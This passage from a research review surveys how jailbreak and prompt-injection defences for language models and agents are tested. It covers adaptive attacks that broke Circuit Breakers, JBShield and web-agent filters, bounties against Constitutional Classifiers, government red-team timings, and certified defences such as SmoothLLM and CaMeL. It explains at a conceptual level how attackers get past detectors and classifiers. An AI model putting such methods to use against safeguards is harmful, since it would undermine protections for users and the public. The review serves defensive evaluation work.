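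A month later, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) published the first re-test, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. They were suspicious of the 9.6% success rate reported for the embedding attack. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. The attack changes those numbers directly, by any amount, and the results don't have to match real words. Such an attack should nearly always succeed, and researchers working on image classifiers had learned to treat the failure of an unlimited attack as a warning sign.

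Schwinn and Geisler changed how the attack took its steps and what text it started from. This raised its success rate from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama 3 8B and from 15.7% to 57.2% on Mistral 7B. When they also generated 20 answers during each attack and counted the attack as successful if any answer was harmful, both rates reached 100%. They did not tune any of these changes.

Schwinn and Geisler's embedding attack had a 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers, which refuted the claim that the defence resisted such attacks. They noted that this was little evidence about a company's chatbot, because an attacker can't alter embeddings without the weights, and that the attack also reached 100% on ordinary models such as Llama 2. They also mentioned that other researchers were already finding handwritten jailbreaks that worked on Circuit Breakers.

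Another gap in designers' 2024 tests was that most attacks fitted into a single message. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced human attackers to hold whole conversations with models protected by four defences. These attackers did markedly better than six automated attacks, and their successes make up a public collection of 537 conversations. The attackers also recovered dangerous biology knowledge from a model treated with RMU, the unlearning method that TAR's designers used for comparison.

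Best-of-N reached a 52% attack success rate against Circuit Breakers in December 2024. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reached 100% on HarmBench with their reinforcement-learning attack. Unlike the embedding attack, this one produced ordinary text that anybody could type into a chat window, although finding that text required access to the model's probabilities for particular words.

### Agents that use the web

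*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang et al., 2025) appeared seven months before *The Attacker Moves Second*. Zhan, Fang and colleagues designed an attack for each of eight defences against prompt injection, and all eight defences failed. The researchers believed they were the first to use such adaptive attacks to test the safety of language-model agents, which suggests that earlier defences had not been tested this way.

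Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested agents that navigate web pages by looking at screenshots and clicking, whereas Zhan and colleagues worked with text. They placed ordinary-looking pop-ups, such as a request to sign in again, on copies of ten real websites. The pop-up's button led to a harmful address that didn't appear on the screen. An attack succeeded if the agent downloaded a file, typed something into a fake sign-in page or granted a permission before the defence intervened. The adaptive attacker used the defence's responses to rewrite the pop-up for up to ten rounds.

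The adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average, both for agents that see only the screen and for agents that also get a list of the page's buttons and fields. The same pop-ups with fixed wording already averaged 78% for the first kind of agent and 81% for the second, so adaptation accounted for only a small part of the success. Several defences had cut the success rate of an older benchmark's pop-ups, which state their malicious purpose openly, to nearly zero, but they failed on the new pages because those pages looked different.

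Adapting the attacks did matter against the defences that had seemed to work. SnapGuard, which inspects screenshots, held the success rate of fixed attacks to 15.9% on agents that also get the page's elements, but adaptive attacks succeeded 80.6% of the time. Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms had come from a check of the page's visual complexity, which the plain borders of the test pages happened to trigger. The 2017 digit detector that relied on black border pixels had much the same problem.

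Zhang and colleagues then tried to repair another detector, WARD, by retraining it on their attack pages. The attack success rate fell from around 90% to 0%, but false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for agents that see only the screen and to 76.7% for the others. The success rates before retraining match those for the fixed pages, so the 0% seems to come from a static test on the kind of page WARD had just been trained on. Nobody has shown that the rate would stay at 0% if the attacks were adapted again.

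### JBShield and its replacement

JBShield is a jailbreak detector that reads a model's internal representations. It computes one score for how harmful a prompt seems and another for how much it resembles a jailbreak, and raises an alarm only if both are high. Its designers reported a 0% attack success rate on Llama 3 8B, including against attacks they had adapted to it. But Derya and Sunar (2026) write in *Revisiting JBShield* that the original paper doesn't describe those attacks in detail, and that they could find no public code for them.

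JBShield flags a prompt only when two scores are both high, so an attacker has to lower only one of them. Derya and Sunar still needed three attempts to exploit this. Their first attack only weakened the model's tendency to refuse, and JBShield detected nearly every prompt, leaving success rates of 1% to 6%. Their second targeted only the detector and reached 50% at best, because many prompts that got past it no longer produced a harmful answer. The third did both and averaged 46.2% over five settings, with a best of 53.4%. It reached 30.7% when the part of JBShield that adjusts the model's internal values was also turned on. If they had stopped after the first attack, JBShield would have looked robust, as would the best detector of 2017.

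(They count successes as a share of the prompts for which their program produced an attack. In the best setting that was 88 prompts out of 100, so 53.4% means about 47 of the original 100 requests.)

They replaced JBShield with their own detector, RTV, which checks three layers of the model and the last five tokens of the prompt. It flags any prompt that looks unlike both ordinary harmless prompts and ordinary harmful ones. RTV caught all 164 prompts they had made against JBShield. They then designed two new attacks with full knowledge of RTV, and the better one succeeded 7% of the time.

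This is the best result for a repaired defence among these re-tests, and the designers attacked their own work. But the result covers only one model and allows false alarms on 5% of ordinary prompts. RTV was also worse than JBShield at catching some older jailbreaks. It detected 58% of those from PAIR, a program that writes natural-sounding prompts, while JBShield detected 77%. Other researchers have got past similar detectors by altering embeddings, which Derya and Sunar haven't yet tried on RTV.

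### Why static test sets go stale

An attack prompt usually gets into a test set because it worked on some model. Once it's public, developers can train later models to refuse it, and designers of defences can train on it too. A later model may then score well on the test because it has learned to refuse that particular prompt, which doesn't protect it against new ones.

Some old jailbreak prompts now work less well than asking a model directly. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested DAN, a famous jailbreak that asks the model to play a character without rules. With five tries per request, DAN succeeded on 95% of harmful requests to Vicuna, compared with 58% for the plain request. On GPT-4o, DAN succeeded on 0% and the plain request on 7%. On Claude Sonnet 4, the rates were 1% and 5%. Luo and Han think modern safety training has taught models to refuse these fixed characters.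 A developer who tests with DAN today will therefore measure a lower attack success rate than one who sends the plain requests.

Researchers also can't use a stale test to tell a good defence from a bad one. In Nasr and colleagues' experiments, AgentDojo's fixed template succeeded 0% of the time against GPT-5 Mini, both without any defence and with each of the seven defences they added. The search succeeded against these eight systems between 47% and 81% of the time.

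New attacks don't fully test a defence if they were written for the wrong target. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, began their tests by optimising attacks on Gemini 2.0 without a defence and then running them against the defended model. They correctly call this non-adaptive, because the attacker has learned nothing about the defence.

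### Does an unlimited budget make the test unfair?

Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has a lot of computing power. A designer could fairly object that almost any defence can be broken with enough of it, and that a defence can be useful if it forces attackers to use a lot.

They reply that they were asking whether each defence works, and that how hard it is to break is a separate question. Computer security normally assumes a well-equipped attacker. They accept that some defences are secure because breaking them would take more computation than anyone has, as in cryptography, but they don't think a defence that a cluster of graphics chips can break in 24 hours belongs in that category.

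In practice the dispute matters less than it seems, at least for the defences tested on AgentDojo, because attacking them did not require a data centre. Where the search succeeded, it needed a median of between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and defence, and it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. However, testing with too few queries can make a defence look stronger than it is. The attack on Data Sentinel did badly at first, then found a few inputs that partly worked and improved quickly.

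The objection is stronger for RTV. The best attack on it took an average of 514.5 steps per prompt, 13 times as many as the attack on JBShield, and most attempts reached the limit of 600. Derya and Sunar argue that more steps wouldn't help much, because successful attacks took 181 steps on average. They may be right, but Nasr and colleagues' standard would require someone to run the longer attack. Either way, the 13-fold difference is worth reporting as a claim about how much computation an attack needs.

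### Access that real attackers lack

Some of these attackers had information that an outsider wouldn't. The search against the filters had access to whether each filter flagged the text and with what confidence score, and the contestants could read the agent's reasoning. Someone who plants text on a website usually learns very little about what the agent did with it.

This objection weakens some of the results, especially the embedding attack on Circuit Breakers. There are two good replies for the others. The first is that keeping the defence secret made only a modest difference when the researchers measured it. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, Nasr and colleagues succeeded 76% of the time when their search had no information about the defence, and 95% when it had full information.

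Second, attackers can develop an attack on one agent and use it on another. Zhang and colleagues took pages that had worked on one agent and tried them, unchanged, on two agents built on other models and protected by the same defences. Average success rates were between 84% and 95%. An attacker who can set up a copy of the defence can therefore do all the trial and error on that copy.

### Defences in layers

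Companies rarely rely on a single safeguard, so testing each defence alone could make the whole system look weaker than it is. If two filters each independently miss 10% of a fixed collection of attacks, only 1% should get past both. This calculation doesn't hold for an adaptive attacker, who keeps searching until they find an input that both filters miss.

Nasr and colleagues tested some defences in pairs. Meta SecAlign is a retrained version of Llama 3.3 70B, so the two models can be compared directly. With PIGuard in front, the search succeeded 61% of the time against the ordinary Llama model and 64% of the time against Meta SecAlign. Adding the second defence therefore didn't lower the success rate, though it raised the median number of queries from 45 to 93. With MELON, switching to Meta SecAlign lowered the rate from 95% to 84%.

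Luo and Han are more optimistic. They tested 15 defences against jailbreaks, alone and in combination, and conclude that well-chosen combinations give substantial safety with little loss of usefulness. However, they chose attacks that worked well on models without these defences, and limited them to single messages. Their results are good evidence that combined defences stop existing jailbreaks, but not that a particular combination would withstand somebody who spent a week attacking it. Nasr and colleagues tested only pairs, so longer chains of safeguards remain an open question.

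### Errors by automated graders

An attack that optimises a score can earn a high one by exploiting the grader instead of beating the defence. When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, their program found that repeating a phrase many times made the model likely to repeat it too, which scored well but showed nothing useful about the defence. They say they checked all the attacks by hand to make sure that none exploited the scoring. The risk is smaller on AgentDojo, which checks whether the agent actually sent the email or changed the file. Even that check was sometimes wrong during the contest, and human judges settled the appeals.

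Schwinn and Geisler's 100% result is more exposed to this problem, because counting the most harmful of 20 answers to each request gives the grader 20 chances to make a mistake. They checked 20 answers by hand and found one that the grader had wrongly labelled harmful, though other answers to the same request were harmful. They then checked 20 answers that the grader had labelled safe and found that three were harmful, so its mistakes don't seem to have inflated the result. The rates before they generated extra answers, 51.7% and 57.2%, avoid this problem and are still several times what the designers had reported.

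## Timed attempts by experts to break deployed safeguards

The re-tests of published defences measured how often attacks succeed, but companies that offer models to the public often report how long skilled people tried to break a safeguard and whether they managed it. In the best-known result of this kind, people spent thousands of hours attacking Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Attackers later found universal jailbreaks for a version of the system that refused far fewer ordinary requests.

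### How testers count effort

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report flaws. To test a safeguard, it gives participants a list of harmful questions and pays according to how many a jailbreak gets the model to answer. The company reports the total hours participants spent. A government institute usually uses a small team of specialists, often with the developer's help, and reports how long the team took to find a universal jailbreak.

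A safeguard can look much stronger when measured by the total time all participants spent attacking it than by the time the successful attacker needed. In one of Anthropic's bounties, participants spent about 1,736 hours in total and found one serious jailbreak, which took its finder 30 hours. The total better indicates how a typical attacker would fare because it includes everyone who failed, while the finder's time better indicates what the best attacker can do.

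Testers concentrate on universal jailbreaks because serious harm usually takes many steps. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If a process has ten steps that all need a detailed answer, and the attacker gets one try at each, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. With unlimited retries, the attacker would need only about 17 tries on average to get through all ten steps. But a novice may not know when to retry, because non-experts usually can't check a scientific answer, as the paper points out. A universal jailbreak reduces the need for retries because the same method works at every step.

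### How Constitutional Classifiers work

The original system uses two safety classifiers, one to check the user's input and one to check the model's output as it is generated. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules that divides content into permitted and forbidden categories. For chemical weapons, the rules permit explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals.

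Sharma and colleagues produced training examples by having a model without refusal training write questions and answers in both the permitted and prohibited categories. They then translated and reworded the examples, combined them with known jailbreaks, and used a model to generate further attacks. The classifiers need the permitted categories to learn which chemistry not to block.

The output classifier has to act before the reply is finished. For each reply, its training minimises

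sum over *t* of [ −log *p*(correct label for the whole reply | first *t* tokens) ] + λ · (loss on predicting the text)

The label records whether the whole reply is harmful, so the classifier learns to predict from the beginning of a reply whether the rest will be harmful. The second term, weighted by λ, preserves its general ability to predict text. When the estimated probability of harm passes a threshold, the system cuts the reply off. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more innocent users.

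### The private bounty

Anthropic ran its first bounty through HackerOne, a company that manages such programmes. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 took part actively, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Participants were given ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 per report. Anthropic told them how the system was built. For most of the programme, they could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total.

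Sharma and colleagues estimated the participants' time at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody timed the participants directly. The researchers divided the usage logs into time slots, counted the slots in which each person was active, and adjusted the totals using hours that participants reported in surveys. They acknowledge that the self-reports may have made the estimate too high.

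A model without safeguards first answered the ten questions to set a baseline for success. Another model turned those answers into lists of key details, and a grader counted how many of the details each jailbroken answer contained. An answer passed if it scored at least half the average score of the answers from the model without safeguards.

None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, but nine passed on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report passed on more than five. Whether anyone found a universal jailbreak therefore depends on the definition, because those nine reports passed on most of the questions, but half the detail an unguarded model gives may be too little to be dangerous.

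The grading also had errors in both directions. Many of the best reports looked more serious than they were, because they had reworded a question until it was nearly harmless or had produced an answer so long that it happened to include enough of the listed details. But an answer with half the detail earned payment, so participants had little reason to push for more.

One report seemed to be a universal jailbreak until Sharma and colleagues traced it to a programming error. The system sent users up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged a reply. It makes sense to leave the report out when judging the classifier, but the text would be just as useful to an attacker whichever component had failed.

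The most serious limitation is that the prototype that people attacked was too strict to use, refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues then built a usable version, which added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They tested this version only with automated attacks involving questions about chemical weapons. It blocked over 95% of 5,681 attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. The attacks included new kinds of jailbreak and some aimed at systems with classifiers, but nobody had tuned them against this version.

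### What later attackers found

Anthropic followed the bounty with a public challenge in February 2025. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, later wrote that people had spent more than 3,700 hours attacking Constitutional Classifiers, with one fully successful attack. These figures appear to describe the public challenge, because the private bounty had a different number of total hours and no full success. One success in 3,700 hours still fits the claim that the system takes a lot of work to break.

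Anthropic's later tests cast more doubt on the original result. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with separate input and output classifiers that refused only 0.073% of real traffic. Attackers sent it 695,000 queries and found 13 high-risk jailbreaks, defined as those that pass on more than five of eight questions at half the detail. Four passed on all eight, and the attackers who found them reported taking an average of 27 hours.

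The private bounty's clean result therefore did not carry over to a version that people could use. The prototype's strictness is the obvious explanation, but the later tests also involved a different model, a different number of questions, and rewards that reached $25,000 or more for the best reports.

The design also had a weakness that strict thresholds may have hidden. The output classifier checked replies without the question, so it could miss a reply that looked harmless by itself but was harmful as an answer. Sharma and colleagues had foreseen this and trained the input classifier to block prompts designed to produce such replies, but some attackers got past it.

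Two of these attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. A model that gets more than half of these questions wrong is much less useful for building a weapon. But Cunningham and colleagues think the difference between the two attacks is a bad sign, because it suggests that attackers could find others that do less damage to the model's abilities.

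### The successor of January 2026

The obvious repair was an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the question. It cost 50% more to run than the earlier pair, so Cunningham and colleagues looked for ways to use it less often. In their final system, a probe checks every conversation first. The probe is a weighted sum of numbers that the model has already computed while writing its reply, so it costs almost nothing. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the two scores:

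final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

An oversensitive probe is acceptable because it only triggers a second check and does not refuse anyone. The probe and the second check also tend to make different mistakes, so they work better together than either does alone.

| System | Running cost (first row = 100) | Real traffic refused | High-risk jailbreaks | Passed on all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
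| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 1 |
| Two stages, without the probe | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0 |
| Two stages, with the probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0 |

In Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company says that the final system has the lowest rate of successful attacks it has ever tested and that nobody has yet found a universal jailbreak for it. The saving in cost is large and easy to measure. The gain in robustness is much less certain, because it rests on a single jailbreak. If the final system were exactly as easy to break as the one before it, 198,000 queries would produce 1.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and there would be a 48% chance of seeing one or none. Even at the rate of the first system in the table, the chance would be 12%.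 (This treats the jailbreaks as independent and the earlier rates as exact.)

The claim about universal jailbreaks also depends on a strict definition. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the questions in a domain. The single high-risk jailbreak passed on at least six of eight questions, a majority, and is excluded only because they report the result for all eight.

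The zero for the two-stage system without the probe reflects only what the bounty's participants achieved. According to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The zero is therefore weak evidence that the system would resist better-equipped attackers.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The most widely quoted sign of progress comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), which compares two leading models released six months apart. The institute's experts took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the earlier model and over 7 hours for the later one, roughly 40 times as long.

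The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a 40-fold improvement "between model generations". That phrase is much broader than the evidence, which compares unnamed models only on biological misuse, one of the domains that companies defend most heavily.

Two measurements can't show whether progress is steady, and here other differences are nearly as large as the supposed trend. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who works at the institute, reported times of 5 hours for a jailbreak on biological misuse and 10 minutes for one on other harmful content. The subject can therefore change the time 30-fold within the same generation of models. The choice of model also matters, because some recent models were still vulnerable to basic public jailbreaks. Depending on which two models from this collection are compared,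 the results could show rapid progress, no progress or a decline.

The two times also measure different kinds of work. The expert who broke the first model found and applied a public attack, so the 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent inventing it. The second model required a new attack. If that attack became public and the developer did not fix it, the next person might also need only 10 minutes. Closing off known attacks is real progress, but it does not mean that inventing a new one became 40 times harder.

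The institute credits the progress to the companies that added more layers of defence. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In a comparison based on attacks from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute also found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

### Cyber safeguards in 2026

Most of the attack times the institute published in 2026 were for cybersecurity safeguards. The institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over several steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version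 worked.

OpenAI tested the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, much more heavily. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which describes the tests before release, reports an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used over 700,000 hours of computation on graphics chips, or about a month on a thousand chips.

OpenAI judged the jailbreaks by how many tasks an attacker could complete on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. With blocking turned off, Sol completed 83.0% of tasks under the best jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With blocking on, Sol completed 10.0% under the same jailbreak, and after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, it completed none. The 0% result is useful for checking the repair, but it doesn't show how well the safeguards would stop an attack OpenAI hadn't already seen.

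The UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI went through several rounds in which the institute reported jailbreaks and OpenAI fixed them. The institute found new universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. By the launch in July 2026, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks reported to it, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

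These times are for cyber misuse, so they don't continue the earlier comparison, in which the 40-fold rise was for biology. But they are a reason not to extrapolate from that rise. Another 40-fold increase in the following six months would have brought the time to about 280 hours, or seven working weeks.

The available jailbreak figures for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, come from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that internal and external testing also found the new model significantly more robust. A refusal rate on a company's own tests doesn't show how long an expert would need to break the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute also published a test of Astra in September, but it examined whether the model would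 attack computer systems without permission, not whether experts could jailbreak it.

### How much privileged access helped

OpenAI points out that the institute had advantages real attackers lack. Its testers could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations for danger, knew the exact wording of the policy it enforces, and saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An ordinary user sees little more than a refusal. Four private testing organisations had similar access to the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' labels.

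The objection is reasonable, so "within hours" is probably too short an estimate for an outsider. The size of the difference is unknown, and measuring it would require timing equally skilled testers with and without the extra access. Keeping the defence secret made only a modest difference in Nasr and colleagues' experiments on MELON, but MELON is a much simpler defence.

Testers should also get more access than attackers have because they have less time. An institute has a few weeks before a launch, while attackers have as long as the model stays in use. Extra information lets testers find in days what outsiders might find over months. A jailbreak found this way shows that the weakness exists, even if the time taken to find it is a poor estimate of how long an outsider would need.

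OpenAI also argues that cyberattacks take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, and that if each needed its own jailbreak, the attacker's effort would rise exponentially. As with the ten-step example, this holds if a failure ends the attempt, for instance because OpenAI bans the account. If the attacker can retry the failed step, effort rises roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Neither case applies to a universal jailbreak that keeps working throughout a long task, and the institute found some of these.

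### What hours of failed attack can show

The private bounty's 4,720 hours equal more than two years of full-time work by one person. If every hour had the same chance of producing a universal jailbreak, the rule of three would put the rate at no more than about one per 1,600 hours.

The hours spent on the first bounty average about 26 for each of its 183 active participants. The four people who later found complete jailbreaks for the usable version needed 27 hours on average, and the one who broke the exchange classifier needed 100. Some participants in the first bounty must have spent far longer than the average, but many probably stopped before they had learned enough about the system to break it. Nearly two hundred people trying for a few days each is a different test from one expert working for two years, even if the total hours are the same. The total also counts a beginner's hour the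 same as an hour from someone who has broken similar systems before.

Automation makes hours of human testing an even less reliable guide to a safeguard's strength. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that had produced universal jailbreaks against both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. It presented the work at ICML 2026 as *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*. The institute says the Anthropic system it attacked was the one that had withstood 3,700 hours of human attack, so the result does not show that the attack also works on the January 2026 successor. For the older system, the 3,700 hours are now weak evidence of how well it would resist an attacker who has such a program.

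Counting computing time instead would not solve the problem. OpenAI ran particular search methods for 700,000 chip-hours, and the institute's testers still found universal jailbreaks that OpenAI had to fix. A long automated search can miss an attack that a person with a new idea finds in an afternoon, and programs can also find attacks that many people miss.

The 30 or 100 hours of work has to be done only once, and anyone who gets hold of the finished jailbreak can use it in minutes until the developer fixes it. A company that hosts its own model can fix a jailbreak once it learns of it, and a bounty gives finders a reason to report what they have found. But an attacker who wants to use a jailbreak has a strong reason to keep it secret, so the company may never learn of it.

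## What mathematical proofs and secure system design can guarantee

The tests described so far cover only attacks that somebody tried. A mathematical proof can also cover attacks that nobody has invented yet, provided they stay within its assumptions. For image classifiers, researchers have proved that sufficiently small changes to a picture will not alter its label. Proofs for language models cover much less, because an attacker can change a prompt in so many ways. For agents, a more promising approach is to accept that planted text will sometimes fool the model and to limit what the agent can do when that happens.

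### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee that works with any image classifier. To label an image, the system makes many copies and adds random noise to every pixel value in each copy, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. It then runs the classifier on all the copies and returns the most common label.

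Suppose the classifier gives a noisy copy the top label with probability at least *p*, where *p* is more than a half. Then no change to the image with an L2 size below *R* can alter the system's label, where

*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability *p*. For σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, *R* = 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16.

The proof works because an attacker who changes the image by a distance *d* also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by *d*. The old and new clouds overlap, so the classifier can't treat them completely differently. In the worst case, all the copies that get another label lie on the side towards which the attacker moves. Even then, the top label keeps a probability of at least

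Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ)

In the example, that is 91% at a distance of 0.5, 63% at 1, and 50% at 1.16. At any distance below 1.16, the top label keeps its majority, whatever method the attacker uses to find the change. The proof assumes nothing about the classifier, so a hidden gradient can't invalidate it.

The guarantee ends at the radius. Cohen and colleagues also proved that for any larger change, some classifier with the same *p* would switch labels. A particular classifier might still keep its label, but nobody can tell from *p* alone. The radius is also small in practice. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L2 change of 1.0 can move one value across its whole range, or 1,000 values by 8 of the usual 255 levels. A sticker on the object, or a slight sideways shift of the picture, usually makes a far larger change. Other kinds of noise can certify regions of other shapes, according to *An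 Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), but the designer still has to choose a shape in advance.

In practice, *p* has to be estimated from samples. Cohen and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. When every copy gets the same label, the calculation is the same as the one for 500 failed attacks in the first section. That earlier bound was useless against attacks from a new source, but here the defender chooses the noise being sampled, and the theorem extends the result for that noise to every attack within the radius.

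The guarantee requires a loss of accuracy and a lot of computation. On ImageNet, the system gave the correct label with a certified radius of at least 0.5 for 49% of images, and with a radius of at least 3 for only 12%. The second result used more noise, which lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 67% to 44%. Certifying one image took 110 seconds. Labelling an image without certifying it took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but this faster version returns no label when the vote is close, and an attacker can cause that with a change slightly smaller than *R*.

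### Certificates for prompts

A small change to a prompt is much harder to define. Attackers also have no reason to keep the change small, since they don't mind if the prompt looks strange. Two defences from 2023 therefore come with narrower claims.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents erase-and-check, which protects against added text such as the optimised suffixes described earlier. It runs a safety filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to a limit of, say, 20. If the filter flags any version, the system blocks the prompt. The proof is that if an attacker adds at most 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the versions the filter checks is the original request. The system will therefore block the prompt if the filter would have flagged the original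 request by itself.

With Llama 2 as the filter, the certified detection rate was 92%, and the system correctly passed 97% of harmless prompts. The proof holds for every possible suffix of up to 20 tokens, but the 92% is a measurement on one public collection of harmful requests. An attacker can look for requests among the other 8%, or use 21 tokens. (A smaller filter reached 100%, after training on requests from the same collection.)

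Covering more general attacks soon becomes impractical. If the attacker can scatter the added tokens anywhere in the prompt, the system has to try every way of deleting them. For a prompt of 100 tokens, there are more than 10^20 ways to delete 20.

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapted smoothing to text. The system makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters in each at random, and runs the model on all of them. A judge classifies each answer as harmful or harmless, and the system returns an answer that matches the majority classification. Changing a few characters usually stops an optimised suffix from working. With enough copies, the attack success rate fell from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both.

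The certificate depends on that fragility. It assumes that a suffix stops working exactly when at least *k* of its characters change. From *k*, the length of the prompt and the share of characters changed, Robey and colleagues calculate the probability *a* that an altered copy is harmless. With *N* copies, the defence succeeds with probability

sum over *t* from *N*/2 (rounded up) to *N* of [ C(*N*, *t*) · *a*^*t* · (1 − *a*)^(*N* − *t*) ]

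where C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of *N*. If *a* is 80%, ten copies give a success probability of 99.4%. But if an attacker finds a prompt that survives most changes, so that *a* is only 20%, the same formula gives 3.3%.

Unlike Cohen and colleagues' theorem, this certificate therefore rests on an assumption about the attack, and Robey and colleagues checked that assumption only on existing suffixes. PAIR, which writes natural-sounding prompts, is harder to disrupt, and SmoothLLM only halved its success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. Robey and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, which did no better than the ordinary ones, but they optimised it on a simplified stand-in for the defence. The random changes also make the model less useful. In one setting, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. *Defending Large Language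 Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) proposes rewording the prompt instead of changing random characters, and supports the method with experiments on three models and three attacks.

Paraphrasing defeats both certificates. Erasing tokens from a reworded request doesn't restore the original wording, and a reworded request may keep its meaning when a few characters change. An attacker can also spread a request over several turns, so no single prompt contains it. Neither proof covers retraining, and someone with the model's weights doesn't need it because they can run the model without the defence.

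### CaMeL and security by design

CaMeL, a 2025 design for agents, uses two language models and an ordinary program called an interpreter, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. It doesn't try to recognise attacks. The first model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps to take. The second model reads untrusted material, such as emails, and extracts information from it but can't use tools. The interpreter runs the first model's program and makes the tool calls.

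Suppose a user asks the agent to send a report to the address given in the latest email. The first model writes a program that opens the email, has the second model extract the address, and sends the report there. If the email also contains an instruction to delete the user's files, the files are not deleted, because the program has no step that does this. But a planted instruction could still make the second model return the wrong address. CaMeL therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it, and the interpreter checks these labels against a security policy before each tool call. The interpreter can then stop a confidential report from going to an address that came from an untrusted email.

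*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this guarantee and applies it to a planner like CaMeL's. If the system labels some data as untrusted, changing that data cannot affect any value that the system treats as trusted. Like the smoothing theorem, this holds for every attack, including new ones. The guarantee depends on correct labels, though, and if a user pastes in text from an attacker, the system will wrongly label that text as trusted.

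CaMeL's designers tested it on AgentDojo, which contains 97 user tasks and 629 combinations of a task with an attack. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) report in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injections succeeded within its threat model. CaMeL used almost three times as many tokens as the undefended agent. Edoardo Debenedetti was the first author of both CaMeL and the benchmark. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had warned in *AgentDojo* that a fixed set of attacks isn't enough to test a defence.

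A loss of seven percentage points is modest, but the loss can be much larger on other tasks. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested CaMeL against attacks that tamper with the user's own task. The attacks succeeded only 1–2% of the time, but the agent completed only about 13% of tasks even without an attack, which left attackers few opportunities. The researchers wrote CaMeL's security policies for this test themselves, so better policies might have blocked less legitimate work. *Learning to Inject* (2026) objects more generally that an agent loses much of the flexibility that makes agents useful if it must settle its plan in advance.

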